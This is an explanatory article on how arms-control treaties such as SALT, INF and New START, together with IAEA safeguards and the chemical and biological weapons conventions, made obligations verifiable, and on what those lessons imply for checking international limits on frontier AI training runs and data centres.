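# What arms-control verification teaches about writing and checking AI rules

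## What does it mean to verify an obligation?

Verification means finding out whether a party that has accepted a rule is keeping it. States developed most of its methods for arms control, the agreements by which they limit or give up weapons, because a government that disarms while its rival cheats may end up worse off than with no agreement. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), lists three purposes: detecting breaches, deterring them, and letting parties that comply demonstrate it. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board about the most capable general-purpose AI models, gives the same list. Like arms control, proposals to limit how states and companies build and release such models raise the question of how outsiders would find out about a breach.

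An *obligation* is whatever a treaty, a law or a public commitment requires a party to do or not to do. Most proposed AI obligations use a few technical terms. Developers build a model by *training* it, which means running a program that adjusts billions of numbers, the *model weights*, until the model performs well on many examples. *Inference* is running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, so a thief would want the weights. Training and inference at large scale both need thousands of *chips* specialised for AI, such as graphics processing units (GPUs). Operators house these chips in *data centres*, which Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks them, defines as one or more neighbouring buildings with a common owner or operator and hardware specialised for AI.

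The size of a training run is usually measured in *FLOP*, which are single arithmetic operations of the kind these chips perform. A model's *training compute* is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Ten thousand chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in sixty days. A *compute threshold* is the amount of training compute above which a rule starts to apply. An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as how much it would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction.

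### From monitoring to enforcement

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a simple rule for the United States and China. Each would declare in advance any training run above a compute threshold, and neither would carry out a run of that size without declaring it and accepting monitoring. Suppose both have signed an agreement to follow this rule.

*Monitoring* means collecting information about what a party does. In Daley's scheme, laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters keep tamper-evident records of how they use their chips, and a jointly governed secretariat compares reports from those records with inventories of chips. If the records from one site showed several thousand chips busy for six weeks on work that matched no declaration, that alone would not establish whether anyone had violated the agreement.

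*Verification* uses such information to judge whether the party is meeting its obligation. Analysts would ask whether six weeks on that many chips could add up to a run above the threshold, and what else might explain the records, such as inference for customers, scientific computing, or a clerical error. They might request access to the site. But the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) warns that extra data can complicate the analysis if they are unreliable or conflict with what the analysts already have.

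The next step is the *judgement of compliance*, the official finding that a party has or has not broken the rule. The Congressional Research Service treats it as a political act, in which leaders decide whether an ambiguous activity matters and whether they can accept the risk. Inspectors usually don't make this judgement. Ifft notes in *Witness for the Prosecution*, an essay on international organisations and arms control, that inspection teams may report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation". This restriction keeps their visits from turning into confrontations, and allows for findings that need evidence from outside the site. In the example, Washington or Beijing would make the finding, guided by whatever the two had agreed beforehand to count as a significant breach.

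*Enforcement* is the response to a finding. Daley suggests graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or the suspension of reciprocal market access. A state can also protest in private, take its own countermeasures, or leave the agreement. A finding may also bring no response. In 2003 the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, reported North Korea's non-compliance to the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. Neither body had acted by the time Ifft wrote.

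Writers divide this chain differently. UNIDIR counts gathering information as part of verification, while Ifft reserves the word for the political judgement and observes that popular usage covers both. It helps to separate the steps because they fail for different reasons. A better sensor can close a gap in the evidence, but it won't make a reluctant government accuse another of a violation. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US–Russian Arms Control*, studied how Washington and Moscow handled compliance disputes under three nuclear treaties and concluded that success often depended more on politics than on technical matters.

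### The two tests

Verifiers can do little with a rule unless it meets two conditions. *Observability* means that an outsider can detect the act or object the rule concerns. *Distinguishability* means that a breach leaves different evidence from compliance. The second term comes from Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception*, which applies it to military and civilian uses of a technology. For example, a battleship looks different from a cargo vessel, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. Here, the term covers any prohibited activity and any permitted activity that resembles it.

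A large AI data centre is easy to observe. Such sites can cost tens of billions to build, and nobody can build one discreetly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* presents a public database that tracks their construction through satellite images, permits and other open sources. Epoch AI's *Methodology* derives estimates of a site's power capacity and its chips' computing capacity from this material. Outsiders can do all of this without asking the operator.

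Daley's rule concerns undeclared training runs above a threshold. A satellite image of the same building shows halls, cooling equipment and power lines, but a company needs all of these whether it is training a new model or serving an old one to millions of customers. Epoch AI notes that operators may use such sites to experiment on models, train them and deploy them, and Daley adds intelligence analysis and military programmes. Observing the building is therefore not enough to distinguish a breach from ordinary business.

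Monitors can better identify what chips are doing by measuring closer to them. A facility's total electricity use can mislead because other work can follow the same rhythm as training, and in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), loads of that kind scored as training. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the power draw of a single GPU with a fast probe and separated training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy. That is a good result, but it comes from one chip on a laboratory bench, and using the method would require getting a probe next to a rival's hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists classifying what chips are doing when their owner wants to mislead the monitor as one of the core difficulties of verification.

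The result of each test therefore depends on how the rule is worded and where the monitor observes from, not on the technology alone. If the two states had instead agreed to build no AI data centre above a certain power capacity, satellite images and permits would do much to verify compliance, because the breach would be the building itself. But that rule would also block a great deal of harmless computing. Like a compute threshold, it limits a *proxy*, something measurable that stands in for the real concern. A rule can pass both tests and still be a bad rule if its proxy is a poor match for the danger. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make the related point in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that proving a model used fewer than some number of operations does not show whether the limit addresses the danger that prompted it.

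A nuclear warhead in a bunker can't be seen from orbit, but a radiation detector a few metres away can pick up neutrons and gamma rays from the material inside the warhead and help confirm what it is. The monitor's problem is getting close enough to take this measurement.

### Declared and undeclared activity

A verifier can check *declared activity* by starting from a party's report, but has to find *undeclared activity*, which the report leaves out, before checking it. Nuclear inspectors therefore distinguish the correctness of a declaration from its completeness. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) recounts that IAEA inspections had in practice concentrated on declared material at declared facilities until 1991, when the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme showed how much that could miss. In 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional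 Protocol, a model agreement that obliges states that adopt it to report more and to admit inspectors to more places.

Baker and colleagues apply the same division to AI work that uses thousands of chips over several months. For declared work, a verifier would check that the models and their outputs were produced as the developer claims, and that the models have the properties the rule requires, such as a given evaluation result. For undeclared work, the verifier would check that the declared uses account for all the computing done in known data centres, and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. The accounting check is easy to overlook, but undeclared work can also take place in a known data centre, for example at night.

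States have two main ways of collecting the information. *National technical means* are a state's own monitoring tools, such as satellites, radars and electronic surveillance, which it operates without the other side's cooperation, with or without a treaty. The first US–Soviet limits on strategic missiles relied on these alone. *On-site inspections* require an agreement that allows them. The course chapter *Verification and implementation* distinguishes between baseline inspections, which establish what is there at the start, routine inspections, which follow a regular schedule, and challenge inspections, which respond to a suspicion. Satellites can search a whole country for large objects, but seeing inside a building takes an inspector, and someone must first decide which building to inspect.

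Even together, they can miss what a state hasn't declared. Ifft points out that an international body may know enough to say that a state has broken a rule, but should be slow to certify that a state is keeping one, because its inspectors may have missed the relevant site, visited it at the wrong time, or interviewed the wrong people. He adds that, taken to extremes, this principle would mean no compliance question could ever be closed.

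### Safeguards and arms control

Nuclear verification comes in two main forms, and people who write about AI often switch between them without noticing. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, with James McKeon, 2026) separates the two by purpose. The IAEA's *safeguards* check that a state's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian, and aim to detect in good time any diversion of enough material to matter for a weapon. In arms-control verification, states that have agreed on a restriction check each other's compliance. The restriction is very often a ceiling on weapons that both sides mean to keep.

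Inspectors' access differs between nuclear safeguards and arms control. States that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must place all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities under safeguards. During a visit, they mostly have to protect commercial information, such as a plant's design. Arms-control inspectors visit military sites, under protocols that, according to Mayhew and colleagues, tend to ban whatever they do not expressly allow. Mayhew and colleagues also describe safeguards as concerned above all with whether a declaration is correct and complete, and arms control as concerned mainly with whether declared weapons match their declared numbers, types and locations.

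The AI proposal that most clearly resembles safeguards is a reporting scheme outlined by the UN Scientific Advisory Board. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the computing would check the notification before granting access to its chips. Panda says that people writing about AI usually turn to the IAEA model for this kind of domestic oversight of training or inference. Daley's rule belongs with arms control because it binds two rivals to a reciprocal bargain. Baker and colleagues combine the two approaches. They want methods that work even against a state determined to hide a breach, and their search for hidden chips, like a safeguards inspection, checks whether a state has declared everything.

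There are good reasons to combine safeguards with arms-control verification, since a hidden data centre would defeat a limit between rivals just as a hidden enrichment plant defeats a safeguards agreement. But the IAEA example shows only that states will accept intrusive inspection of civilian plants. An AI data centre may run commercial products and intelligence work on the same chips. Inspectors from a rival state would be asking for the access that safeguards allow, at a site with the kind of secrets that arms-control protocols protect.

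### Who checks whom

Rivals such as the United States and China would check each other, directly or through a joint body. Small states mostly cannot do their own checking. Ifft asks how Bolivia is supposed to judge technical claims about Iran's nuclear activities. Bolivia relies on an international organisation to do this.

Within a country, a regulator checks companies. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes laws and initiatives in the European Union, the United States and China under which oversight bodies audit developers and developers report on their own systems. It adds that self-reporting does not remove the need for outside checks. A regulator is better placed than a rival state because the law can give it power to demand records and punish refusal, and because a company has no intelligence service to help it hide things and no army to guard its sites. Evidence that a method works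 on companies is therefore weak evidence that it would work on states. However, Daley notes that governments would sign an international agreement and then depend on laboratories, cloud providers and chip makers to carry out much of it. Each government would have to bind its own companies by law and decide how far to rely on its rival's regulator.

Companies might also check each other. Discussing recent calls to "pace" frontier development, Panda asks how developers that promise to hold back would know whether the others, at home or abroad, were keeping the promise. A developer has no right to enter a competitor's data centre, and would be unlikely to want competitors in its own. Developers could instead accept an auditor they all trust, or rely on employees who are free to report a breach. Cloud companies, by contrast, know how many chips a customer rents and for how long, and the UN board's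 reporting scheme depends on that knowledge.

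## How did arms-control treaties write limits that could be checked?

When the United States and the Soviet Union first limited their long-range nuclear weapons, in 1972, neither had inspectors on the other's territory. A limit was worth writing only if a satellite or radar could reveal a breach. Later treaties let inspectors in, so negotiators could set more ambitious limits, but a breach still had to be visible and look different from permitted activity. Negotiators put much of their work into the wording. Six drafting devices stand out in the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow. Agreements on nuclear material and on biological and chemical weapons needed others.

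### Launchers instead of warheads

Each government worried about the other's warheads, which are small and sit under the nose cone of a missile or in a bunker. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) instead limited launchers, meaning the silos that hold intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and the launch tubes on submarines. Silos are large and stay in one place. Under the interim agreement of 1972, SALT I, both sides agreed not to start building any more fixed ICBM launchers.

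SALT II, signed in 1979, allowed each side 2,400 launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981 (American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*). On the day they signed, the two governments declared holdings that add up to 2,283 for the United States and 2,504 for the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to dismantle about 250 to meet the 1981 limit.

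The number of launchers is only a proxy for the strength of a missile force, and the negotiators knew some of the ways a state could evade a limit on it. A state could keep spare missiles beside a silo and reload it, so SALT II banned storing extra missiles at launch sites and developing systems for rapid reloading. A state could also enlarge a silo to take a bigger missile, so the treaty capped any increase in a silo's internal volume at 32%. These rules were probably harder to check than the main limit, since silos are easier to count from a satellite than to measure for depth.

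Even a count of launchers could be ambiguous, because whether a new silo was a new launcher depended on what went inside it. *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, published by the Heritage Foundation, an advocacy think tank, lists new silos for launch-control centres among the alleged Soviet breaches of SALT I.

### One test marks the whole type

Counting launchers became a poor way to estimate warhead numbers once a single missile could carry several warheads, each aimed at its own target (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs). The Soviet RS-20 had flown with ten re-entry vehicles but took up one launcher, just like a missile with a single warhead. SALT II therefore set lower ceilings for launchers of missiles with MIRVs, including 820 for ICBMs. But satellites could not show how many warheads a missile in its silo carried.

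The negotiators wrote a counting rule. If a state had ever flight-tested a type of missile with two or more independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), every missile of that type counted as having them, even if the state had also tested it with only one re-entry vehicle. Similarly, once a launcher had held or fired a missile with MIRVs, all launchers of its type counted, except those used for tests and training. The treaty also counted every ICBM launcher in two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, against the MIRV limits.

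The rule moved observation from the silo to the test range, where radars can track a missile in flight. It worked because a military would be reluctant to rely on a multiple-warhead missile it had never tested. SALT II also closed a loophole by counting rehearsals. If a missile went through the manoeuvres of aiming and releasing a warhead without releasing one, each such manoeuvre counted against the number of re-entry vehicles allowed for that type.

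The United States and the Soviet Union accepted counting rules that could overstate what each side had, in exchange for numbers they could check. The United States had tested its Minuteman III missile with seven re-entry vehicles but deployed it with no more than three, and had to promise separately in SALT II to stay at three. The START I treaty of 1991 kept the method, counting any new type of missile as carrying the largest number of re-entry vehicles with which its owner had flight-tested it (U.S. State Department, *START Treaty*).

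### A ban on the whole class

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in December 1987, banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Article IV gave each side three years to eliminate its intermediate-range missiles and launchers, after which neither could possess any (Reagan Library, 1987). From June 1991, a single SS-20, the best-known Soviet missile of this class, would have been a breach wherever it was found, whereas under a ceiling of 820, finding one missile would not show that the limit had been exceeded. The two sides destroyed almost 2,700 missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet (Glaser, 2024, *Nuclear Arms Control & Verification*).

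The treaty also brought in inspectors on an unprecedented scale. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 2019), an official American history dating from 1993, describes inspections at 130 Soviet sites and 31 American ones. US planners expected to need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year. Inspectors confirmed the initial declarations, watched missiles being destroyed, checked that closed sites had stopped work, and returned at short notice. Each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years, then 10 a year for another five, a total of 185.

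The Acronym Institute reports 1,391 inspections over the thirteen years to 2001, 851 by the United States and 540 by the Soviet Union and its successors. Interfax's *RF, US Military Observers Hold Last Rotation Under INF Treaty* gives lower figures of 770 and 440. A breakdown by the Federation of American Scientists shows 554 Soviet and Russian inspections by June 1994, already more than either of the other sources' totals, and half of those fall under continuous monitoring at a factory. The sources probably differ in how they count the teams that rotated through the two monitored plants.

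A ban on a class of missiles still has to define the class, and this treaty defined it by range. Long after inspections had ended, the United States and Russia accused each other of violations, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. The hardest problem in telling banned missiles from permitted ones had come much earlier, at a factory that made one of each.

### The factory gate at Votkinsk

The Soviet Union wanted to keep building the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty permitted. It assembled the SS-25 at Votkinsk, a closed city near the Ural Mountains, in the same plant that had assembled the SS-20. Harahan explains that this worried the Americans because the first stages of the two missiles were physically similar, and both missiles left the factory in canisters of similar size and weight, on similar railcars. Someone watching a railcar pass through the gate could not have told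 which missile was inside.

The treaty text, as printed in the Los Angeles Times (1987), let each side build a permitted missile with one stage "outwardly similar to, but not interchangeable with" a stage of a banned missile, provided it made no other look-alike stage. The two missiles therefore had to differ somewhere. The banned SS-20 had two stages and the permitted SS-25 had three, and their second stages were 2.87 and 3.07 metres long, respectively. Telling a legal missile from an illegal one depended on detecting that 20-centimetre difference inside a closed canister.

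Up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the plant. They watched its exits day and night and patrolled its 4.7-kilometre perimeter, but they could not go in. When a railcar came out, they measured it to see whether it could hold a banned missile. If it could, a cable pulled the car through a building that housed CargoScan, an industrial X-ray machine. The image let them measure the length and diameter of a missile's second stage without opening the canister.

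The American inspectors could also choose a missile at random, up to eight times a year, and have its canister opened. This guarded against the plant shipping an SS-20 hidden in an SS-25 canister, because its managers could not know which canister the inspectors would pick.

Soviet inspectors had matching rights at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah, which had made motors for the banned Pershing II missile. Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left the plant each week. The Soviet team used a measuring tape and a fixed rod to check whether a cargo was larger than the Pershing II's first stage, and chose not to install an X-ray machine.

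The treaty authorised imaging equipment such as CargoScan, an X-ray scanner, but the two sides still had to negotiate how to operate it. American inspectors reached the Votkinsk plant in July 1988, but the scanner was not in place until January 1990. Until then they relied on measurements and on looking inside canisters. On 1 March 1990 they asked to scan a missile. Soviet officials refused to move the railcar into the scanner because of unresolved concerns about the storage of magnetic tapes, joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. The Americans watched the car for eight days, and it left unscanned after they had looked inside the canister. Two more cars also left unscanned. Secretary of State James Baker protested, experts from both countries spent five days at the plant, and the scanner was in use by the end of the month.

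### Visible differences

The drafters of SALT II had faced a similar problem with bombers. The Soviet Union used some Myasishchev heavy bombers as tankers and flew a version of the Tupolev-95 against submarines. Counting all these aircraft as bombers would have been unfair, but exempting the tankers on the Soviet Union's word would have invited cheating.

SALT II exempted an aircraft of a heavy-bomber type only if it had "functionally related observable differences", which were features that national technical means could detect and that showed the aircraft could not do a heavy bomber's job. The differences had to relate to function because an owner could add or remove a visible mark, such as a stripe of paint, overnight. Removing equipment that a bomber needs changes both how the aircraft looks and what it can do.

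The Soviet Union agreed to give its 31 Myasishchev tankers such differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force. The treaty exempted the submarine hunter by name. The rule on cruise missiles was looser for existing heavy bombers. Those not equipped to carry long-range cruise missiles only had to look different on the outside from those that were. SALT II also required new or converted silos for missiles with MIRVs to look different from silos for other missiles.

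One Soviet aircraft, the Tu-22M or "Backfire", did not fit this approach. The dispute was about whether it could reach the United States, and refuelling in flight could extend its range. President Carter got a written statement from Leonid Brezhnev instead of a visible difference. It said that the Soviet Union did not intend to give the aircraft intercontinental range and would not raise its production rate, which Brezhnev confirmed would not exceed 30 a year. Intelligence agencies could try to estimate production, but they could not use satellites to confirm what the Soviet Union intended.

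There is little evidence of how well visible differences would have held up, because they were tried only briefly and informally. Neither side ratified SALT II, and both observed it until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

### Declarations and identifiers

New START, in force from February 2011, used the access that earlier treaties had established. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, it also capped launchers and bombers, deployed or not, at 800. Glaser notes that START I assigned a fixed number of warheads to each missile type, while New START counted something closer to the real number on each missile. Inspectors therefore had to be able to check individual missiles.

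Each side declared what it had and where, labeled every missile and bomber with a unique identifier, and notified the other side of changes. Inspectors could then visit a base, pick an item, and compare its identifier and location with the declaration. A missile with no valid identifier, or one in the wrong place, would be evidence of a breach even if no one had counted the whole force. The Arms Control Association adds that missiles that weren't deployed had to stay at specified facilities, which eased fears of hidden stocks.

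Sampling lets inspectors check warhead declarations without examining every missile. Suppose one missile in ten carried more warheads than its owner had declared, and inspectors checked one randomly chosen missile on each visit. The chance of finding at least one false declaration in *n* visits would be 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or about 65% after ten visits and 88% after twenty. New START allowed 18 inspections a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* The calculation holds only if the owner cannot predict the choice or swap the missile after learning of it. It also covers only missiles at sites inspectors may visit.

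The system depended on continued cooperation. The NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, records that Russia refused inspections from 2022 and suspended the treaty in February 2023, and that the United States then withheld its own data and refused Russian inspections. Russia said it would keep to the central limits, but the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. Satellites could still count silos, but without inspections nobody could look under a missile's nose cone to count the warheads, so the assessment could not be certain.

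In September 2025 Moscow offered to observe the limits for one more year, without verification. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no agreed reply. Twelve days later a senior State Department official denied that any informal arrangement existed, as RFE/RL's *New START* reported.

### Bans on concealment

Satellites are of little use if the other side may cover what it wants to hide. SALT II therefore barred each party from interfering with the other's national technical means, such as satellites, and from deliberate concealment that impeded verification. It also banned shelters over missile silos if they had that effect. Under such a rule, a state that covers a silo has to explain the cover without its rival having to prove what is underneath.

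The ban did not require changes to existing construction or assembly practices, so a factory could keep working under a roof. The most delicate clause concerned *telemetry*, the measurements that a missile radios to its engineers during a test. The other side could intercept these signals to work out what the missile could do. SALT II let each party encrypt its telemetry unless doing so impeded verification. This standard was awkward to apply because a government that complained about encryption would have to explain what it needed to read, and so reveal something about what it could intercept.

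START I added a provision, quoted by Glaser, that let one side ask the other to display its road-mobile missile launchers within a chosen area. The owner then had to open the shelter roofs and leave each launcher beside its shelter or halfway out, so that satellites could count the launchers. New START dropped this requirement.

### How much is missing, and for how long?

One missile over a treaty's limit is clearly a breach. A breach is harder to define for nuclear material, because a plant that processes tonnes of powder and liquid cannot account for every gram. The IAEA therefore had to decide how large a loss its inspectors should be able to detect, and how quickly.

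The International Atomic Energy Agency bases its detection goals on a *significant quantity*, roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for processing losses. Its detection deadlines, called timeliness goals, reflect how long it would take to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb. That could be days or weeks for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Low-enriched uranium would take longer because it needs further enrichment first.

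| Material | Significant quantity | Detection deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Inspectors apply these figures through a balance, much as an auditor would:

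*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

Because measurements are imperfect, the result is rarely zero, even when nobody has taken anything. An error of 1% on 800 kilograms of plutonium is 8 kilograms, which is one significant quantity. At a large plant, inspectors may therefore not be able to tell from the balance alone whether a bomb's worth has been taken, so they also use seals, cameras and checks on the plant's layout.

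A limit on nuclear material is also a limit on a proxy, but a well-chosen one. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that obtaining the material is the hardest step in making a nuclear weapon, and that uranium and plutonium are relatively rare and give off radiation. But the accounts kept of this material cover only what states declare, so they missed Iraq's secret programme.

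### Bans that turn on purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, defines what it bans by purpose. Its parties may not develop, produce or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. A laboratory could grow a dangerous bacterium to test a vaccine or to fill a weapon, and the two cultures can look identical. The quantity may indicate the purpose, but the convention sets no numerical limits.

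The convention also has no inspection body. A state that suspects a breach can consult the other parties or complain to the UN Security Council. Talks on a verification protocol failed in 2001, and *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) blames major powers for blocking it. Inspectors would have helped, but they would still have had to infer what a laboratory meant to do with material it could lawfully possess.

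The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also bans toxic chemicals according to purpose, but it adds lists that inspectors can work from. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with almost no peaceful use, such as sarin, and a state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 includes ingredients with modest commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol, which is used to make both inks and mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene. Plants must declare their work with listed chemicals above set amounts, such as one tonne a year for thiodiglycol and 30 tonnes for phosgene. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit a selection of these plants.

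The lists and the general ban make up for each other's weaknesses. Inspectors can compare a plant's records and samples with a list, but a chemist can invent a poison that is not on it. The general ban still covers that poison if someone makes it as a weapon. The members added the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1 only in 2019, the year after an attack with one in Salisbury, England, but using them as weapons was already a breach.

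Any member can also demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse, but it may protect secrets unrelated to the convention. No state has ever requested one. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari observe in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) that challenge inspections tend to go unused when the suspected violator has a powerful patron. They propose that an AI treaty let unusual patterns in computing trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. Governments would still have to agree in advance on which patterns would trigger an inspection.

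### How common is verification?

Most arms-control agreements are less demanding than the INF Treaty. Some rough counts come from a two-day research sprint at Uppsala University in April 2026, where about 60 arms-control professionals, early-career researchers and students worked with the university's database of agreements. Their short articles are a useful first look, but they had little time to check how the database classifies each treaty.

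Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight: verified compliance, self-reporting, consultation, and no oversight. Nearly 40% had no oversight. They found 17 new agreements with verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Their top level is supposed to require an independent body with a right of access, but it includes INF and START, whose parties inspected each other, and SALT, which had no inspections. It is therefore safer to read that level as "some form of verification".

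Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties did their own inspections 95% of the time. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution 47.4% of the time. This makes sense, since two states can arrange mutual visits far more easily than a hundred can. Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as parties doing their own inspections.

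The same paper counts ten clauses against interfering with national technical means and seven bans on concealment, all in bilateral treaties, and concludes that such protection in a multilateral AI treaty would be new. However, Article XV of the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which 22 states signed, contains both kinds of clause, so a multilateral precedent exists.

*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how demanding their verification is, using six variables that include the number of mechanisms, the depth of access, and whether inspections happen automatically. START I scored highest at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84 and INF at 53.74. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. Wan, Miars and colleagues chose the weights themselves, so the decimals mean little, but the order fits the treaty texts. Agreements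 on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, with many exceptions. The researchers attribute the highest scores mainly to political symmetry, since Washington and Moscow had equal reason to demand strict checks and equal ability to insist on them.

These scores don't measure whether verification worked. Baker reviewed that question for nuclear agreements and found no known major failure in the strongest system of each kind, including INF, START and New START. Those systems detected every known attempt at serious cheating, though there were few, while weaker predecessors had missed some. The record would not include violations that nobody found.

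## What makes a violation look different from permitted activity?

Arms-control negotiators looked for differences one weapon at a time, down to a 20-centimetre difference between two rocket stages at Votkinsk. Vaynman and Volpe asked more generally which technologies make it easy to tell military from civilian use, and whether states found those technologies easier to limit. The features that make those uses easy to tell apart can also help to distinguish a breach of an AI rule from permitted work.

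### Four kinds of difference

Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by four attributes. *Physical properties* include size, shape and material. A dangerous microbe, for example, is too small to see and may have several peaceful uses.

The *development pathway is* how a state designs and makes a weapon. A weapon that needs its own factories and techniques is hard to disguise, but if it shares them with a civilian product, the state can claim to be making that product instead. In an online appendix, Vaynman and Volpe describe the inspectors whom the Allies sent into German factories after the First World War to distinguish general machinery from machinery intended for weapons, such as lathes for making artillery. Many machines could do both jobs, and one firm, Rhein-Metall, made artillery under the guise of railway work.

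The *deployment pattern* is where and how the owner uses the technology. In the 1970s, American and Soviet space rockets stood above ground at launch centres, while missiles built from the same technology sat in silos at isolated ranges.

*Speed of conversion* is how fast an owner can turn the civilian version into the military one. If a factory needs a year to switch from trucks to tanks, monitors have a year to notice.

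A difference is more useful when hiding it makes a weapon less effective. A navy could once disguise a metal warship as a merchant vessel, but the changes made it a worse warship. SALT II applied the same logic by requiring differences related to an aircraft's function.

### What else would an inspector see?

When two activities look alike from outside, a monitor can try to inspect them more closely. How much this harms the inspected state depends on *integration*, which is how widely its armed forces and economy use the technology. Vaynman and Volpe measure integration by the technology's range of uses and by how cheap each additional unit is, because cheap technologies spread.

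Suppose two states agree to limit armed drones, and inspectors visit a civilian drone factory to check that it makes none. They might find a weakness that the country's military drones share, estimate how many drones the country could build in a war, learn which plants to bomb, or copy the power system of a profitable commercial model. By contrast, an inspector at a uranium enrichment plant can learn a good deal about the country's nuclear industry but very little about its tanks or aircraft.

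A technology can be more integrated into military use than civilian use, or the reverse. Armies use artillery widely, but civilians use it for little besides triggering avalanches safely. Only specialised military units handle chemical weapons, while the chemical industry supplies much of the economy. Chemical companies therefore pressed for limits on inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, to protect their trade secrets.

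### Twenty-four technologies

Vaynman and Volpe tested these ideas on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapons platforms. They split the technologies that changed greatly over time into periods, which gave 29 episodes. They rated each episode low or high on distinguishability and on integration, then studied what happened when states tried to negotiate limits.

| Type of technology | Expected obstacle | Episodes | Examples | Result |
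|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | Little | 2 | Long-range rockets from 1970, spacecraft before 1970 | Agreements on both |
| Easy to distinguish, many uses | Inspections reveal too much | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Many agreements, with no inspections or restricted ones |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | Monitors must look closely | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology | Agreements on three |
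| Hard to distinguish, many uses | Both | 5 | Cyber weapons, recent drones, spacecraft from 1970 | One agreement, with serious verification problems |

Long-range missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets. When Washington and Moscow discussed a missile freeze in 1964, American intelligence knew where the main Soviet launch facilities were, but the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military. The United States asked to inspect both, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, missiles had moved into silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, which made the SALT agreements easier to reach.

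Space weapons, by contrast, became harder to distinguish from civilian spacecraft. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 had no verification provisions, because American officials expected to recognise a satellite carrying a strategic weapon. In the 1970s spacecraft became better at manoeuvring and docking, and one that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock to sabotage it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans said the shuttle was a civilian vehicle but struggled to find a way for Moscow to verify this. Inspections might have helped, but by then satellites supported ordinary military forces as well as commercial services, and the Reagan administration judged in a 1984 report that the risk of disclosure was unacceptable. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed to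 produce a ban.

Peaceful nuclear technology is also hard to distinguish from military nuclear technology, because the same plant can enrich uranium for reactors or for bombs. States accepted inspections anyway. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors working for the IAEA would steal industrial secrets from West Germany's nuclear plants. But they did not mention any military risk beyond the nuclear programme, and they saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that their country was not building a bomb.

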